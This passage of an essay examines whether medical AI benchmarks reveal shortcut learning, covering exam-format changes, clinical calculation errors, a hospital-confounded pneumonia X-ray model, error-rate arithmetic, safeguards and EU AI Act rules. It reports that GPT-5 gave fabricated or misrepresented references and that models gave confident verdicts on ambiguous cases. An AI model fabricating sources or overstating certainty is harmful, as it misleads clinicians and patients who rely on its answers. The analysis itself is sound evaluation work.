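In *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested 28 models on a similar change to exam questions from many subjects. They report that accuracy fell by 30% to 50% when "None of the above" was correct, but changed little when it replaced a wrong option. In an earlier study they cite, students also did worse when this option was correct, with the average score falling from 61% to 42%. That drop is larger than those of DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, though the exams were different.

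The drop also depended on the subject, at 18% in college mathematics and 61% in questions on human aging. Someone who has calculated an answer can see that it is missing from the options, but the "best" treatment may only mean the best one listed.

Part of the problem may be that models avoid choosing "None of the above." Tam and colleagues trained a small Llama model on such questions, which raised its accuracy from 28.5% to 57.7% when that option was correct. But accuracy fell from 64.1% to 54.7% when it was wrong. The model had apparently learned to choose the option more often, whether or not it was right.

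The drops Bedi and colleagues measured therefore show that exam scores depend on the format, but they are weak evidence that models take shortcuts on medical questions. The test would have been more informative if it had also included the same option as a wrong answer and if doctors had taken both versions.

Newer models do even better on ordinary exams. In *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* (2026), GPT-5, Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all scored above 95% on Japan's national medical examination. These scores don't measure how well the models would do on changed questions.

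### Clinical calculations

Medical calculations are closer to school mathematics. *MedCalc-Bench* (Khandekar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models could apply 55 calculators that doctors use, such as equations for kidney function and scores for the risk of a blood clot, to 1,047 patient notes. GPT-4 did best, with 50.9% correct when the prompt included a solved example and 37.9% without one.

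One patient had total cholesterol of 215 mg/dL, HDL cholesterol of 10 and triglycerides of 385. The question asked for LDL cholesterol, which the benchmark calculates as total cholesterol minus HDL minus a fifth of the triglycerides:

215 − 10 − 385/5 = 215 − 10 − 77 = 128.

GPT-4 wrote the right formula with the right numbers but miscalculated the result as 142. When it wasn't given a solved example, only about 13% of its errors were arithmetic slips like this. In 57% it got the rule wrong, and in 30% it took the wrong facts from the note.

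Doctors don't have to memorise these rules, so the test was harder than the real task in that respect. When Krohn-Grimberghe added each calculator's specification to the prompt in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (2026), the accuracy of the mid-range model GLM-4.6V rose from 51.9% to 81.5%. Krohn-Grimberghe also found more than 20 errors in the benchmark's calculators. For example, a misspelled variable removed the points for liver disease from every patient who had it. In another audit, *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025), three physicians recalculated the 50 cases in which the original and revised answers differed most.

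Scores on a corrected version are much higher. *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (Zhong, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports 86.7% for a system in which GPT-5.5 writes a program for each calculator, a small model extracts the values from each note, and the program computes the answer. The small model alone scored 69.5%. The paper also cites a score of 86.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with Python, which is not meaningfully different from the system's score.

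Results were much worse in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), which tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. On realistic cases, their average score for clinical calculation was 0.39 out of 1, and the best model scored 0.62. The two benchmarks use different tasks and scoring rules, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of unfamiliar cases. Still, the gap shows that a high score on one medical calculation test may not carry over to another.

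Both benchmarks measure how often models fail, but neither changes a problem to break a particular shortcut. The known causes of failure are mostly missing knowledge, misread notes and faulty arithmetic. Scores also vary with the test procedure, which may explain why base models often outscored instruction-tuned ones in Munjal and colleagues' MedCalc results.

### The hospital as a clue

A good medical example of a shortcut comes from image recognition. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed signs of pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH ones.

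A network trained to detect pneumonia in X-rays from two hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same hospitals, but 0.815 on X-rays from a third hospital system, in Indiana. The AUC is the probability that a network ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

The hospital alone was a strong clue to whether an X-ray showed pneumonia. Mount Sinai supplied about 91% of the pneumonia cases but only 20% of the X-rays without pneumonia. Ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray as more likely to show pneumonia than every NIH one, without using the images, gave an AUC of 0.861. When Zech and colleagues tested the network on each hospital separately, which made this clue useless, its AUC was only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH.

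A network trained to identify the hospital from an X-ray was right for more than 99.9% of the images from these two hospitals. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right, but the network could also identify the hospital from most other parts of the image.

To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates caused the problem, Zech and colleagues trained networks on samples that differed only in those rates.

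| Pneumonia rate in training, Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate in training, NIH | AUC, same hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

As the hospital became a better clue, scores rose on the familiar hospitals but not in Indiana. Giving the NIH the higher rate had a similar effect. Only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia, so the figures there are imprecise and the apparent fall from 0.732 to 0.641 could partly be chance. The widening gap between the two columns is much stronger evidence, and neither harder images nor a different disease can explain it.

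An ordinary change of hospital was enough to break the shortcut, which supports the second step of the argument for image networks. For language models, it is harder to say which patients are unfamiliar. The ten models in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* scored almost perfectly on knowledge of clinical guidelines but averaged only 0.16 for recommendations in realistic cases. Those cases may have been harder as well as less familiar, and part of the scoring was strict. For example, a model earned credit for matching evidence to a case only if it named a supporting source.

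### Whether users would notice the errors

*CURE-Med* (2026), a study of medical reasoning in several languages, found that the most frequent failure was a well-structured answer with incorrect clinical reasoning. In some of these answers, the model matched symptoms to a familiar pattern without ruling out other diagnoses.

Checking a model's references doesn't reliably reveal such errors. In *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026), GPT-5 scored above the average for senior residents on a postgraduate orthopaedics exam, but a third of its references were fabricated or misrepresented. These faulty references appeared with correct and incorrect answers alike.

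GPT-5's explanations may be more useful. Its reasoning was usually good when it answered correctly, and often incomplete or inconsistent with the official explanation when it answered wrongly, though the researchers did not score this formally.

*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) found a similar link between models' diagnoses of hospital patients and their justifications. Ten models were tested, and the scores for the two parts were less than 3 points apart in all 3,033 results. A model could still recognise a familiar pattern and then write the standard justification for it, as Claude 3.5 Haiku apparently did when it explained its addition. The study therefore goes too far in concluding that the close scores rule out superficial pattern matching.

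These researchers also judged the model's reasoning by comparing it with an expert panel's. A doctor using a model in practice has no expert reasoning to compare against, so an error that is obvious to a grader may be much harder for the doctor to see. The third step of the argument is therefore plausible for users who read quickly or lack expertise, and less certain for a specialist who checks the reasoning.

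### How unfamiliar cases change the error rate

Suppose that a model is right on 98% of familiar cases and 78% of unfamiliar ones. This gap is slightly wider than o1-mini's between the simple and hard edits of MATH-Perturb. If a tenth of all cases are unfamiliar, the error rate is

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 22% = 1.8% + 2.2% = 4.0%.

Suppose a model gets 2% of familiar cases and 22% of unfamiliar cases wrong. A test with only familiar cases would put its error rate at 2%, so we would expect 200 mistakes in 10,000 cases. If 1,000 of those cases were unfamiliar, the model would make about 400 mistakes, and about 220 of them (55%) would be in the unfamiliar cases.

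The overall error rate depends on how common unfamiliar cases are. It would be 2.4% if they made up 2% of cases, and 8.0% if they made up 30%. A test that overrepresents difficult problems can also overstate the error rate.

Whether an error rate of 4% is acceptable depends on the alternative. If doctors working alone made mistakes in 6% of the same cases, the model would be an improvement on average. But a shortcut can cause the same mistake for every patient with a certain feature, at every hospital that uses the model. Doctors with different training and habits are less likely to all make the same mistake.

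A trial without failures can still miss a low error rate. If the true error rate is p, the chance of no mistakes in 300 independent cases is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This is 5% when p is about 1%, so 300 cases without a mistake rule out an error rate much above 1% with 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases without a mistake.

The limit applies only to cases like those in the trial. If 30 of the 300 were unfamiliar, the same calculation for those 30 gives a limit of about 9.5%. If none were, the trial provides no evidence about unfamiliar cases.

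### What each safeguard catches

Doing the arithmetic in code prevents slips such as 142 instead of 128, and errors from looking only one column ahead for carries. But it doesn't correct a wrong choice of formula. Krohn-Grimberghe points out that some medical formulas have several versions, such as the 2009 and 2021 versions of a common equation for kidney function. If the model chooses the wrong version, the program will still run it without any arithmetic error.

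Zhong and colleagues' system still got 146 of 1,100 cases wrong. In 80 of them, the language model extracted at least one wrong value. One patient had diabetes and high blood pressure and took atorvastatin, a drug that lowers cholesterol. The model didn't record high cholesterol as a third risk factor, so the program gave a heart-risk score of 4 instead of 5.

In the other 66 cases, the values were right but the program or the form of its answer was wrong. One question asked how much dexamethasone is equivalent to 162.935 mg of hydrocortisone. The program searched for "cortisone" before "hydrocortisone" and found the shorter word inside the longer one. It therefore converted the dose as if the drug were cortisone:

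162.935 × 0.75 / 25 ≈ 4.89 mg.

The answer key gives 6.029 mg, so the program's dose was about 19% too low. GPT-5.5 had written the program, and Zhong and colleagues had tested it on eight random examples, too few to guarantee that every drug name worked.

Formal proof checking with a tool such as Lean is stricter because it also catches invalid steps that aren't arithmetic. But it doesn't check whether the formal statement matches the user's problem. Lean could certify that 162.935 × 0.75 / 25 equals 4.88805 even though the 25 belongs to the wrong drug. It is therefore most useful in mathematics and in engineering problems with precise specifications, and much less useful for interpreting a patient's symptoms.

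A system can also pass a case to a person instead of answering. The benefit depends on which cases it passes on. In the example with a 4% error rate, passing on all the unfamiliar cases would lower the error rate on the rest to 2%, while passing on a random tenth of cases would leave it at 4%.

Allowing a model to decline to answer does little to prevent errors from shortcuts if the model treats an unfamiliar case as an ordinary one. Every system in *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test of auditing patient records, gave definite verdicts on cases where the evidence was missing or ambiguous. Models also have trouble rejecting flawed questions in medicine, as they do in mathematics. In *GAPS* (2025), most models failed to detect or correct a false premise.

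*CliniCARE-Bench* scores the result separately from the investigation that led to it, and requires evidence for each clinical claim. This can expose a correct answer that rests on the wrong evidence, which a test of final answers would miss. The paper recommends the same approach for finance, cybersecurity and law.

Human review can catch a wrong formula, a misread note or a missed diagnosis if the reviewer knows enough and looks closely. Reviewers are most likely to catch errors when they work through the case before seeing the model's answer, but this saves little time. A reviewer who only reads the answer may accept a mistake because it is fluently written. In the example, unfamiliar cases make up a tenth of the work but contain over half the errors, so reviewing them first would be efficient if staff could identify them. Bedi and colleagues recommend limiting models to supporting roles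 with human oversight until they perform reliably in new situations.

Testing a model on a hospital's own cases would reveal a shortcut that fails there, as the hospital clue did in Indiana, but could miss one that works there. Zech and colleagues found that even within Mount Sinai, a network could identify whether an X-ray came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department. The two used different scanners and had different pneumonia rates, so a network could predict pneumonia from which scanner took the X-ray and do well until the hospital replaced the scanner.

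Some shortcuts work at nearly every hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so a network could learn to detect the tube instead of the collapse. It might score well on average everywhere, yet it could miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis. Local tests should therefore report results separately for such groups and include enough cases from each to give a useful limit on the error rate.

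### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act sets rules for AI systems it classes as high-risk because they could harm health, safety or rights. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, such systems must achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. They must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and how the developer measured it.

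The article sets no minimum accuracy and doesn't explicitly require tests on changed or unfamiliar cases. It asks the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and ways to measure robustness. Until these exist, a developer might report a single average that hides a much higher error rate on unusual patients. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) also identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions.

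The requirements do not apply yet. An amendment postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).
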